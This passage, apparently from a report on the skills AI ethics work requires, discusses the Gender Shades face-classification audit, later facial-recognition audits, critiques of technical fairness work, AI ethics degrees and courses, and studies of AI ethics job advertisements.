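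Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin colour using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. They preferred it to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. Three people labelled the faces, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was off by one type put a face in the wrong group only if it confused III with IV. The annotators judged sex from names, titles and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the categories male and female leave out transgender identities, but the companies' software offered only those two.

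In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each service returned a label, male or female, and IBM's also returned a number for how confident it was. The companies did not disclose their training data. These were the error rates:

| System, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
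|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's gender classifier was almost 94% accurate on the photographs in Gender Shades, but darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the people pictured, accounted for about 70% of its mistakes.

Photographs from the African parliaments were generally worse than those from the European ones, which might have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its photographs were consistently good and its members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's system made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This was a sensible check, but the South African sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned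 women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as about 10%.

The audit shows which groups the systems misclassified most often, but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) cites later research suggesting that hairstyle, facial structure and clothing may matter more than skin type. Finding the cause would take more engineering, such as software that changes only the skin tone in a photograph.

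### What the work required

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) divide an audit into four stages: discovering a possible harm, choosing a standard to judge the system by, analysing its performance, and getting the results to people who can act on them. Most of the engineering in *Gender Shades* was in the third stage. The last column of this table is an estimate based on the published method.

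| Step | Main knowledge or skill | Engineering needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting that an average hid a failure | Research on face analysis and discrimination | None |
| Choosing the parliaments | Politics and the geography of skin colour | None |
| Collecting the photographs | Patience, or a script to download them | Little |
| Labelling skin type | Dermatology | None |
| Sending the photographs to three services and storing the answers | Programming | Some |
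| Calculating error rates for each group | Statistics | Some |
| Checking whether photo quality explained the difference | Computer vision and experimental design | Little |

Gender Shades sent 1,270 photographs to each of three services. A competent programmer could probably write the software for those 3,810 requests in a day or two, and nobody had to train or modify a model. Technical knowledge mattered more than programming skill. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that each company had chosen the cut-off at which its software calls a face male or female, and that customers could not change it. Making that criticism required knowing that such cut-offs exist.

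Judging by their training, Buolamwini and Gebru seem to have had more engineering skill than the audit required, although degrees and job titles are only indirect evidence of skill. The study grew out of Buolamwini's 2017 master's thesis at MIT, which the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page lists beside the paper. Gebru had a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford and worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies the study audited.

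Even so, the paper seems to have swapped the names of two statistics. Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which for women normally means the share of faces labelled female that really are women's. In the South African photographs, Microsoft's system never labelled a man as female, so this value should be 100% for darker-skinned women. The paper gives it as 76.2%, and gives 100% for the "true positive rate", which is normally the share of women labelled correctly. The finding still holds, because the published error rates make sense as the share of each group that the system got wrong, which is the natural way to read them. But a second person who knew the statistics could have caught the mistake without programming.

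### Later audits

All these error rates are for software from 2017. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' software in August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement, though five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

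*Saving Face* (2020) used a different set of faces and found a gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates of only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. The gap for another company, Clarifai, was 19.1 points. Microsoft and Amazon still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, so they seem to have fixed mainly what the auditors had measured.

Recent tests in Britain concern a different task, identifying people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that British police use to search photographs of people they have arrested. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly suggested a match in 9.9% of searches for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and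 0.04% for white people. At a stricter setting it made no false matches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% when the laboratory set no minimum score.

Other software has different biases. Essex Police used a system from the Israeli company Corsight to look for wanted people in crowds. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that in a Cambridge study published in March 2026, this system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. The National Physical Laboratory found recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better recognition helps someone unlocking a phone, but as a criminologist on the Cambridge study pointed out, it also makes a Black person on a police watchlist more likely to be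 caught than a white person on the same list.

The shortage of darker faces in test data persists. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) found that none of the widely used face datasets it examined, including two made for testing fairness, had many people in the darker half of a ten-point skin tone scale. The researchers used a trained model to label skin tones, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had relied on a dermatologist. Using a model allows an audit to cover far more faces, but someone has to know how to build the model and check its labels.

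### Five traps in technical work on fairness

If a modest amount of engineering can expose unfair software, it might seem that more engineering could make the software fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this way of thinking itself produces errors. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think this works badly for fairness, which is a property of a court or an employer as a whole and not of the software inside it. They describe five traps:

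| Trap | Mistake | Example | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the software's output | A risk score treats two groups alike, but judges do not | How judges use the score |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not fit | A court adopts a "fair" method designed for hiring | Local law and practice |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness | A formula counts dismissals, but the law also asks about the reasons | Law, philosophy and the views of people affected |
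| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change once the tool arrives | Judges concentrate on danger and think less about rehabilitation | Studies of organisations, and pilot trials |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technology | A court builds a risk score when it could release people charged with non-violent offences | The alternatives, and their politics |

A numerical example illustrates the framing trap. Suppose a court uses software to advise judges on whom to hold in jail before trial. The software recommends jail for 200 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B, so by this measure it treats the groups equally. The judges release everyone the software recommends releasing. When it recommends jail, they follow the advice 60% of the time for group A and 90% of the time for group B. They therefore jail 120 people from group A and 180 from group B.

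Testing the software will not reveal this difference. Someone has to collect the judges' decisions or watch them in court. An engineer who then learned about the problem might have the software recommend jail for only 133 people in group B, which would reduce the number jailed to 120. But the software would then treat the groups differently, and the judges may notice and change their behaviour again, which is the ripple effect trap.

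Selbst and his four colleagues include two computer scientists, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, whose own 2015 method is among those criticised in the paper. The group asks technical researchers to learn new skills or work with social scientists, and to consider whether to build anything before considering how. They accept that nobody can model a whole society, and suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge, alongside the technical ones. Because they argue from examples, they cannot say how often researchers fall into these traps.

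Sometimes the missing knowledge was technical, not social. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that Essex Police had taken its plan for a fair setting from tests of another company's software. This is the portability trap, but a little technical knowledge would have avoided it, because a score of 0.6 need not mean the same thing in two different programs.

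### Ratti's three kinds of AI ethics

Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks people argue about the skills of AI ethicists partly because they treat different jobs as one. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), Ratti borrows a distinction between contributory expertise, which is enough to do original work in a field, and interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with people who do that work.

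Researchers in **Ethics and AI** study whether what a system does is compatible with people's existing moral or legal commitments. For example, they might ask whether people have a right to an explanation when a computer turns them down for a loan. They need contributory expertise in law, philosophy or political theory, but only a basic ability to talk with AI specialists.

**Ethics in AI** concerns how to build such commitments into a system, for example by choosing a measure of fairness and adjusting the model to satisfy it. Researchers need contributory expertise in AI. Ratti adds that they also need knowledge of management, because much of this work happens inside companies, where somebody has to persuade colleagues to accept a fairer product that earns less.

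**Ethics of AI** is the study of how a system and the setting where people use it change each other. Ratti's example is software that predicted which American patients would need extra care. It used past spending on health care as a sign of illness, so it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable sign only among people who can get care. Its researchers need contributory expertise in applied ethics, philosophy of technology and the social sciences, and must understand AI better than those in the first group.

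Ratti concludes that no ethicist can reasonably claim to cover all three, and that some familiar criticisms are unfair because they judge one kind of work by the aims of another. For example, it would be unfair to fault a philosopher who defends a right to explanation for not also writing the software that generates explanations.

This settles much of the dispute. A sound argument about rights does not depend on code, so AI ethicists do not all need engineering skill, just as logical induction shows that safety researchers do not all need it. But *Gender Shades* does not fit the scheme neatly. Buolamwini and Gebru compared what software did with a standard of fairness and never looked inside it, which sounds like "ethics and AI". Yet they needed statistics, some programming and a good understanding of how researchers test computer vision, well beyond the basic ability Ratti requires for that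 kind. Ratti himself counts Gebru among the specialists in "ethics in AI". Auditors seem to need a mix of skills that none of the three descriptions quite captures.

The division also leaves open what happens when one group hands its work to another. Ratti is inclined to let the first group set the commitments and the second build them in. This works only if the first group asks for something the second can deliver.

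### Unusable demands and the wrong problem

Ratti cites critics who think ethicists often fail to do this. Munn calls ethical principles for AI so abstract and ambiguous that they become meaningless, and Morley and colleagues find too little guidance on how to put them into practice. Ratti answers that principles, like a constitution, give a general direction, and that each community has to work out its own detailed rules. This is a fair defence of vague principles, but it doesn't address precise demands that are impossible to meet.

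Suppose software predicts which defendants will miss their court date. In group A, 50 of 100 people would miss it, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The software flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags would miss court, and it flags 80% of those who would. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would appear, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%.

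An ethicist may want all three of these rates to be equal across the groups. While the groups differ in how often people miss court, no engineer can achieve this with any useful software that sometimes flags people wrongly. If *p* is the share of a group who would miss court, *v* the share of flags that are right and *t* the share of no-shows that the software catches, the rate of wrongful flags is

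*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the rate differs too. The ethicist could work this out by hand, so she needs some technical knowledge but not engineering skill. The engineer cannot use the formula to decide which rate ought to be equal. Selbst and colleagues suggest that courts should perhaps worry most about wrongful flags, since these keep people locked up, while a firm screening job applications can more easily tolerate interviewing too many people.

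One reply to Munn and Morley is that engineers without social knowledge solve the wrong problem. Ratti cites a similar criticism by Fazelpour and Danks, who say that AI practitioners tend to adopt ready-made fairness tools without asking whether the tools reflect the right values.

*Gender Shades* is a counterexample to the complaint about unusable demands. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to report accuracy for each group and to close the gaps, and the companies reduced the gaps within months. The paper gave no instructions for retraining the models, and the companies needed none because they had their own engineers and a clear number to improve. However, when Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies and related papers, along with audits done outside academia, they found that only some led to the changes the auditors wanted.

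The reply is stronger but imperfect. It explains why earlier testers missed the failure, and perhaps why companies improved one task and neglected others. *Saving Face* goes further and argues that classifying people by gender can harm them even when the software is correct. If so, greater accuracy was never a full solution. But the people who exposed the problem had technical training, so such training does not necessarily prevent people from seeing social harm.

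Engineers also neglect the social side for reasons other than ignorance. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fair AI. They did some socially oriented research, but the need to win grants, find staff, obtain data and publish held them back, and it was often unclear what such research should involve. Most of the ten belonged to the same European project, so their experience may not be typical, but it suggests that a course in sociology would help them less than time and money for this research.

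British police searches show most clearly how little a technical improvement can achieve by itself. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a more accurate version of their system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased version. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that trained staff and an investigating officer check every possible match. But Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police inspectors found in 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. In a survey of 779 users of the police database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match legally counts as evidence of identity, which it does not. The Home Office has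 bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, but according to Big Brother Watch, the inspectors found that police were still using the old system.

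## University courses and degrees in AI ethics

Buolamwini and Gebru came to AI ethics with technical degrees. Other researchers come from philosophy, law or the social sciences, and some universities now offer degrees in AI ethics. Safety researchers who lack engineering skill can take a course of a few weeks, such as ARENA, but AI ethics researchers mostly train at universities. Universities teach some ethics to future engineers. They also teach future ethicists something about AI, but not always how to program.

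### Philosophers in computer science courses

Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme, places philosophers in computer science courses. Computer scientist Barbara Grosz and philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), an account by its creators, says the programme grew out of two popular elective courses, whose teachers kept noticing how easily computer scientists forgot about ethics while working on a technical problem. Simmons told Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, that separate ethics courses can suggest that ethics comes after the "real" work.

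A philosopher and the course's instructor design a module together, usually a single lecture in a semester-long course. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes several. Students in a computer vision course looked at deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos made with AI) and at how the same technology could help show that a picture is genuine. Robotics students debated what happens to work when machines take over some jobs. The introductory course, CS50, is too big for everyone to join a discussion, so philosophers helped add short explanations of ethical issues instead.

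One ethics module per course adds up to little teaching. A student who takes eight courses, each with a single-session module, gets eight sessions on ethics, a third of a 24-lecture course.

Dougherty (2026) notes in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* that between spring 2017 and autumn 2023, Harvard had ethics modules in every major branch of undergraduate computer science except theory. Dougherty proposes some for theory too, including a discussion of about 15 minutes after students have proved Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. In the discussion, students would look for products whose makers promise more than the theorem allows.

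Suppose a company advertises a tool that can examine any program and always tell correctly whether it will ever leak personal data. Students who have learned Rice's theorem can tell that this is impossible without seeing the tool. But a tool that sometimes answers "unsure" is possible, so the company may be exaggerating what a quite useful product can do. Judging the claim takes a fair amount of technical knowledge but no programming.

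The philosophers prepare in a weekly teaching lab. Explore AI Ethics, a directory of teaching materials, describes it as a seminar in which graduate and postdoctoral fellows improve the modules, discuss teaching problems and research computer ethics. The description does not mention programming training. The fellows presumably learn a good deal about each course's subject from its instructor, which would give them roughly what Ratti calls interactional expertise. That may be enough, since the instructor already has the engineering skill.

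At Northeastern University in Boston, students take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before any modules, and the modules share one method for analysing the values in a design, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics (guest post)* (2025). Harvard has no required course and no single method. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, evaluated the Northeastern modules with a survey. Surveys like this are a reasonable way to learn whether students think differently about ethics after a module, but they can't show whether students later build better software, and they are not designed to measure what the philosophers learn about computing.

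### Master's degrees with and without programming

Cambridge's two-year, part-time master's degree in AI Ethics and Society does not require a technical background. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, applicants typically need a good undergraduate degree, such as an upper second (the second-highest class of British degree), and evidence of their commitment to the ethical use of AI. Relevant professional experience can replace the degree. Cambridge asks applicants for a writing sample of up to 5,000 words and a short research proposal, whereas ARENA gives them a coding test.

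One module of the Cambridge course covers the technical foundations and history of AI, and its 2,000-word assignment counts for 8% of the final grade. Three longer assignments, on ethical challenges, governance and research methods, count for 14% each, and a 15,000-word dissertation counts for the other 50%. The research methods come from fields such as philosophy, cultural studies and the social sciences. Cambridge does not list programming as something it teaches or assesses. A student could probably write some code for the dissertation, but the published requirements do not include it.

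Some Cambridge graduates may still be excellent engineers. Many applicants work at technology companies and could have learned to build software before they applied.

Edinburgh's master's degree in Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethics takes one year full-time and is open to people with an upper second-class degree in any discipline, or with other relevant qualifications or experience (University of Edinburgh, *Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). The Edinburgh Futures Institute, which runs the degree, tells applicants that they don't need a coding background and that it will teach them any basic coding a course requires (Edinburgh Futures Institute, *Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*).

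*Insights Through Data*, a University of Edinburgh course open to these students, teaches Python, basic statistics and machine learning. It takes 200 hours: ten of lectures, ten of supervised practical work and most of the rest independent study. An individual programming assignment counts for 40% of the mark and a group project for 60%. *Teaching programming as a computational tool in an introductory data science course* (2024) describes an earlier version, which Sharifi and King taught to 90 students from several degrees. They assumed that nobody could program, and spent three weeks on Python and working with data, three on statistics and two on machine learning.

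A student who did well on this course could probably calculate the error rates for each group in an audit like *Gender Shades*. They would have had less practice at getting software to work on an unfamiliar machine, because teachers set up the notebooks (documents that run short pieces of code) in which students write their code. A good mark for the group project is weaker evidence of skill than one for the individual assignment, since one strong programmer may have written most of the group's code.

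Another option, the University of Edinburgh's *Text Remix (Online)*, teaches beginners to collect text from websites and write simple programs that generate new text. Students submit five creative pieces with a short critical reflection, and work in a group to build something like a chatbot. The course is mainly about creative writing, but collecting data from websites is also useful for audits.

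The University of Edinburgh's *Degree Regulations & Programmes of Study 2025/2026* required every student on the ethics degree to take one of these two courses. Under the *Degree Regulations & Programmes of Study 2026/2027*, part-time online students must instead take 40 credits from a larger set of courses on skills and methods. That set includes two 20-credit courses that involve no coding: *Qualitative Research Skills*, which covers interviews and similar research, and *Building Near Futures (Online)*, which covers imagining possible futures. Some students may therefore now be able to finish the degree without programming.

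By contrast, Northeastern University London's *MSc Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* requires a course called Programming for Data Applications, and the university prefers applicants who already know some programming. An employer who knows only that someone has a master's degree in AI ethics therefore knows very little about whether they can code.

### What the syllabus surveys found

Much of the research on AI ethics teaching started with a spreadsheet of courses. Casey Fiesler, who taught a course on ethics and policy, listed that course and invited anyone on the internet to add others. In a note reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Fiesler wrote that about 50 of the listed courses were in computer science departments and the rest were spread across many disciplines.

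In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019) analysed more than 100 syllabuses. According to Dougherty, the most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science. None of the syllabuses came from courses on the theory of computing.

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can’t Sit With Us*, used Fiesler's list to study 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities, so the two surveys are not independent. The list probably favours courses whose teachers use social media and put their syllabuses online. These departments taught the courses in the second survey:

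| Department | Courses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83 | 33% |
| Information or library science | 54 | 21% |
| Philosophy | 31 | 12% |
| Engineering | 21 | 8% |
| Communications | 21 | 8% |
| Law | 9 | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7 | 3% |
| Media studies | 7 | 3% |
| Business | 6 | 2% |
| Science, technology and society | 5 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 4 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 2% |

Raji and colleagues cite Fiesler's work for the claim that most ethics courses come from within computer science, but in their own table, computer science, engineering and mathematics together account for only 44% of the courses.

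Full syllabi were available for only 84 of the 254 courses, so most of the findings about course content rest on a third of the sample. Only one course taught methods from the humanities or social sciences to supplement computational thinking, and none explicitly discussed the limits of its own discipline. Most gave students no advice on how to find and work with people from other fields, and few if any assigned textbooks had co-authors from different disciplines.

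More recent surveys are smaller. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) covers 24 syllabuses, two-thirds of them from computer science departments. That is twice the share Raji and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that computer scientists now dominate the subject, because the survey looked for courses in AI and related computing, partly by asking people at a conference on computational methods for increasing equity. For *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) searched Google for courses on AI ethics and also found 24 syllabuses, dated 2023 to 2025, of which 10 came from science and engineering departments.

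Hooper was interested in the environment, but only nine of the 285 topics in the syllabuses concerned effects on it, such as the energy that data centres use. Another 194 concerned effects on society, such as bias or job losses. Hooper coded topics, not assignments, so these figures don't show how many courses made students write software.

Many computer science students don't have to study ethics. Dougherty cites a review of 250 programmes in which 33% required a separate course on computing ethics, and another of 100 American bachelor's programmes in which 55% required some ethics teaching. The second figure is higher at least partly because it also counts ethics taught within technical courses.

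### The charge of "exclusionary" teaching

Raji, who had earlier retested face-analysis software with Buolamwini, thinks the gaps in these syllabuses do harm. Raji and colleagues call the teaching "exclusionary" because computer science shuts out the humanities and social sciences, and they shut it out in turn. Computer science courses tend to treat ethics as another computational problem, and a few consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets instead of reading and discussion. Some humanities and social science courses taught that numerical solutions are inadequate, and many relied on theories that an engineering student would never have encountered.

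Raji and colleagues are especially worried about what they call "ethical unicorns", engineers who are expected to solve both the technical and the social side of a problem by themselves after a little training in ethics. They compare this with the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907. The official inquiry blamed the engineers, including Theodore Cooper, but an organisational review found that confused contracts had left it unclear who was responsible for what. In AI, too, executives or sales staff may make the harmful decision. Sometimes they don't tell the engineers what their work is for, and in those cases an ethics course can do little to help the engineers prevent the harm.

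This is a convincing argument against relying on the conscience of individual engineers, but it is weaker as a claim about how the courses affect students. A syllabus shows only what was planned, and philosophers and programmers may still debate each other all term in a course whose syllabus never mentions collaboration. A few hours of ethics might make an engineer overconfident, but might also teach her when to consult a lawyer. Raji and colleagues did not follow any students to see whether they later acted alone.

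The criticism only partly fits Embedded EthiCS, since philosophers help write and teach its modules. But the students mostly stay among other computer scientists and meet a philosopher for one lecture. Kopec, the Northeastern evaluation's lead author, told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that hiring professors in both departments to teach joint courses would solve many problems. One faculty member and a group of postdoctoral fellows ran Harvard's modules, which was cheaper.

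Exclusion also makes it harder for ethicists to learn engineering. Raji and colleagues found that computer science departments seldom explained the equations or programming details in their ethics courses to outsiders. Only five of the 254 courses combined teaching from different disciplines or had prerequisites loose enough to admit students from various subjects. A philosophy student who wanted to learn enough programming to audit a hiring system would probably have done better in an introductory programming course.

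### Missing data on graduates

None of these surveys, evaluations or degree descriptions measures graduates' engineering skill or tracks whether they go into research posts. Edinburgh lists jobs its graduates might do, in areas such as policy, privacy and compliance, and hopes they will act as "translators" between data scientists and managers. It doesn't report how many have found such jobs.

Researchers could fairly easily count how many courses require programming at entry or in an assignment, though this would be only an indirect measure of skill. The 2025 survey accepted only syllabuses that listed prerequisites and expected activities, so the information already exists for those 24.

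A practical test at the start and end of the degree, like the one suggested for ARENA, would be better. Students could repair a faulty script and use it to calculate a hiring model's error rate for each group. Suppose the Edinburgh students who choose a programming course score 40 out of 100 at the start and 65 at the end, while those who avoid it score 25 and then 30. The final gap is 35 points, but it was already 15 at the start, so the programming students gained only 20 points more than the others. Some of that extra gain might be due to greater enthusiasm rather than better teaching.

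Following graduates would take longer and need several universities. Cambridge plans for about 65 students in each intake. If one in ten went into research, six or seven people would be too few to show whether those who could program did different work from the rest. The universities would need to agree on what counts as a research post, trace graduates who don't answer surveys, and ask what each person did on a project. They would also have to include people with doctorates in computer science, philosophy or sociology, since many AI ethics researchers never took a degree with "AI ethics" in its name.

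## Jobs in AI ethics: advertisements and official role definitions

Universities don't report whether their AI ethics graduates can program, but employers do say what they want from people who work on AI ethics. As with AI safety vacancies, these requirements don't show what the people hired can do. They also differ greatly between sources. Job advertisements suggest that AI ethics is largely work for computer specialists, while official definitions of an "AI ethicist" describe an adviser who mostly explains and mediates.

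### Four million advertisements

Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) made the largest count, in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*. They used data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements from more than 65,000 websites. They used 72 keywords to find 4,457,851 American advertisements for AI jobs from 2018 to 2023. They then searched these for 30 ethics keywords, covering terms such as fairness, privacy and bias, and found that 388,107, or about 9%, mention ethics skills. Using a third set of keywords, with terms such as compliance and risk management, they found 367,439 that mention governance skills. Of all these advertisements, 114,913 mention both.

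To find out which skills are typical of ethics jobs, Wiese and colleagues calculated a location quotient. Economists normally use this to measure whether an industry is concentrated in a region. Here it is

(*k*/*n*) / (*P*/*N*),

where *k* is the number of ethics advertisements that ask for a skill, *n* is the number of ethics advertisements, *P* is the number of all advertisements that ask for the skill, and *N* is the number of all advertisements. If a skill appears in 4% of ethics advertisements but only 1% of all advertisements, its quotient is 4. Anything above 1 means that ethics employers ask for the skill more often than employers in general.

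A skill can have a high quotient even if few ethics employers want it. Suppose one skill appears in 0.5% of ethics advertisements and 0.05% of all advertisements, while another appears in 60% and 20%. The first has a quotient of 10 and the second only 3, although the second appears in 120 times as many ethics advertisements.

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* lists the 14 highest-ranking skill categories for ethics jobs in alphabetical order, without their quotients. Four concern business (intelligence, leadership, management and strategy), two concern finance, and two concern scientific or medical research. The others are cybersecurity, educational technology, intelligence analysis, policy analysis, legal compliance and risk management. The governance list has less science and technology and more project management.

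Neither programming nor machine learning is among the 14 categories listed, which is strange. Every ethics advertisement in the study had already matched a keyword for AI skills, and the comparison group was about 39 million advertisements from 2023 for every kind of job, so technical skills ought to have very high quotients. Wiese and colleagues may have left out categories too close to their search terms, but they don't say so. The list is therefore poor evidence that these jobs need little engineering skill.

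The high ranking of legal compliance is also partly circular, because the category includes "data ethics" and knowledge of privacy laws, and privacy was one of the terms used to find ethics advertisements. Outsiders can't check how far the same problem affects the other categories, because the contract with Lightcast prevents Wiese and colleagues from publishing the full list of keywords.

### Who counts as working in AI ethics?

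The results for occupations point much more clearly towards people who build software. These are the five occupations in which the largest share of advertisements in 2023 asked for AI ethics skills:

| Occupation | Share of its advertisements |
|---|---|
| Research scientists in computing | 4.95% |
| Managers of computer systems | 2.70% |
| Data scientists | 2.69% |
| Database architects | 2.51% |
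| Other financial specialists (those without a category of their own) | 2.27% |

The paper's table for governance jobs gives the same five percentages in the same order for a different set of occupations. This is probably a copying error, though the text confirms that the share for research scientists was nearly 5%.

These percentages don't show which occupation has the most ethics jobs. For example, 5% of 2,000 advertisements is 100, while 1% of 200,000 is 2,000. Even so, four of the five occupations are in computing, and Wiese and colleagues conclude that employers closely associate AI ethics with computer professionals.

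Keyword matching helps explain this. If a company advertises for a data scientist to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions, and the advertisement mentions fairness, the study counts it as an AI ethics job. The data scientist may spend one afternoon a month on fairness. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that most people in these jobs would not have "ethics" in their title, and that the study doesn't fully separate specialists from people who spend only a small part of their job on ethics.

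Bittle (2023), in *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings*, also used Lightcast's data but searched more narrowly, for advertisements that combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Only 0.47% of 113,568 American AI jobs advertised in early 2023 matched, or about 530, compared with 9% in the larger study. The two studies also defined AI jobs differently. Wiese and colleagues included skills such as DevOps, a set of practices for releasing and running software, which many engineers use without working on machine-learning models.

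The larger study shows the trend better because its definitions stayed the same from year to year. The share of AI advertisements that mentioned ethics and governance skills rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. Employers seem to have been adding ethical duties to ordinary technical jobs, so the increase doesn't mean that they were hiring many more ethicists.

### Seven occupations

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, read far fewer advertisements but read them closely. Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched three job sites for phrases such as "AI ethics lead" and "responsible AI lead". They found so few that they added vacancies from mailing lists and specialist job boards. In the end they had 79 advertisements from companies and non-profit organisations, and they interviewed 14 people who already held such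 jobs. They sorted nearly all the jobs into seven occupations:

| Occupation | Advertisements | Interviews | Technical demands in the advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Software engineering and languages such as Python; usually a doctorate in computer science or a related field |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Basic programming, data analysis and charts; occasionally machine learning |
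| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | R, Python and SQL; testing models for fairness |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Software development, building datasets and work on large language models |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Practical knowledge of how teams develop AI; often a technical degree |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Familiarity with AI technology |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Technical knowledge combined with management and policy |

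A few other jobs did not fit, such as user interface designer and specialist in finding failures in language models.

Of the 79 advertisements, 42 (53%) were for technical researchers, data scientists or engineers. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy or social science, bringing the number of jobs that may have required at least basic programming to 56 (71%). Rismani and Moon were struck that employers wanted policy researchers who could also analyse data. Their interviewees said people with such a wide range of expertise were very hard to recruit.

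The sample probably leans towards technical jobs, because one of the search phrases targeted researchers and engineers working on fairness or transparency. Some of the technical researchers also worked on safety and alignment, so not all of these jobs are in AI ethics as most people use the term.

Rismani and Moon's interviews show a gap between the advertisements and the people in the jobs. Employers advertising for managers mostly wanted substantial experience with machine learning and, if they named a degree, one in a field such as computer science. Most of the five managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. They had taught themselves about responsible AI by reading and getting to know people in the field, and they lacked some of the experience employers wanted. More generally, the advertisements listed skills from many disciplines, while the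 people in the jobs usually specialised in one or two.

A sample of fourteen people, some from the researchers' own professional network, can't show how common this is. A manager with a philosophy degree may also be able to code. But the managers' backgrounds suggest that employers sometimes ask for more technical training than they insist on. Rismani and Moon interviewed no data scientists or engineers, so they could not check whether the same is true of the jobs where engineering skill matters most.

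### The British government's ethicist

The British civil service's framework for digital careers defines what each specialist does and needs to know. Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist* sets out the ethicist's role. The government first published the definition in August 2022, for a "data ethicist". On 28 August 2026 it added AI to the title and created two junior levels, so the role now has four levels: ethicist, senior ethicist, lead ethicist and head of data and AI ethics.

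The definition lists ten skills, none of which is programming. Three involve communicating with colleagues of different backgrounds or with a project's stakeholders. The others are analysis, empathy and inclusivity, social science, product management, data ethics and privacy, risk management, and problem solving. Each skill has four grades, from awareness to expert. The most junior ethicists need only the first or second grade in nine skills, but they need the third in empathy and inclusivity. They must be able to bring in the views of underrepresented groups and work out how a system will affect different people.

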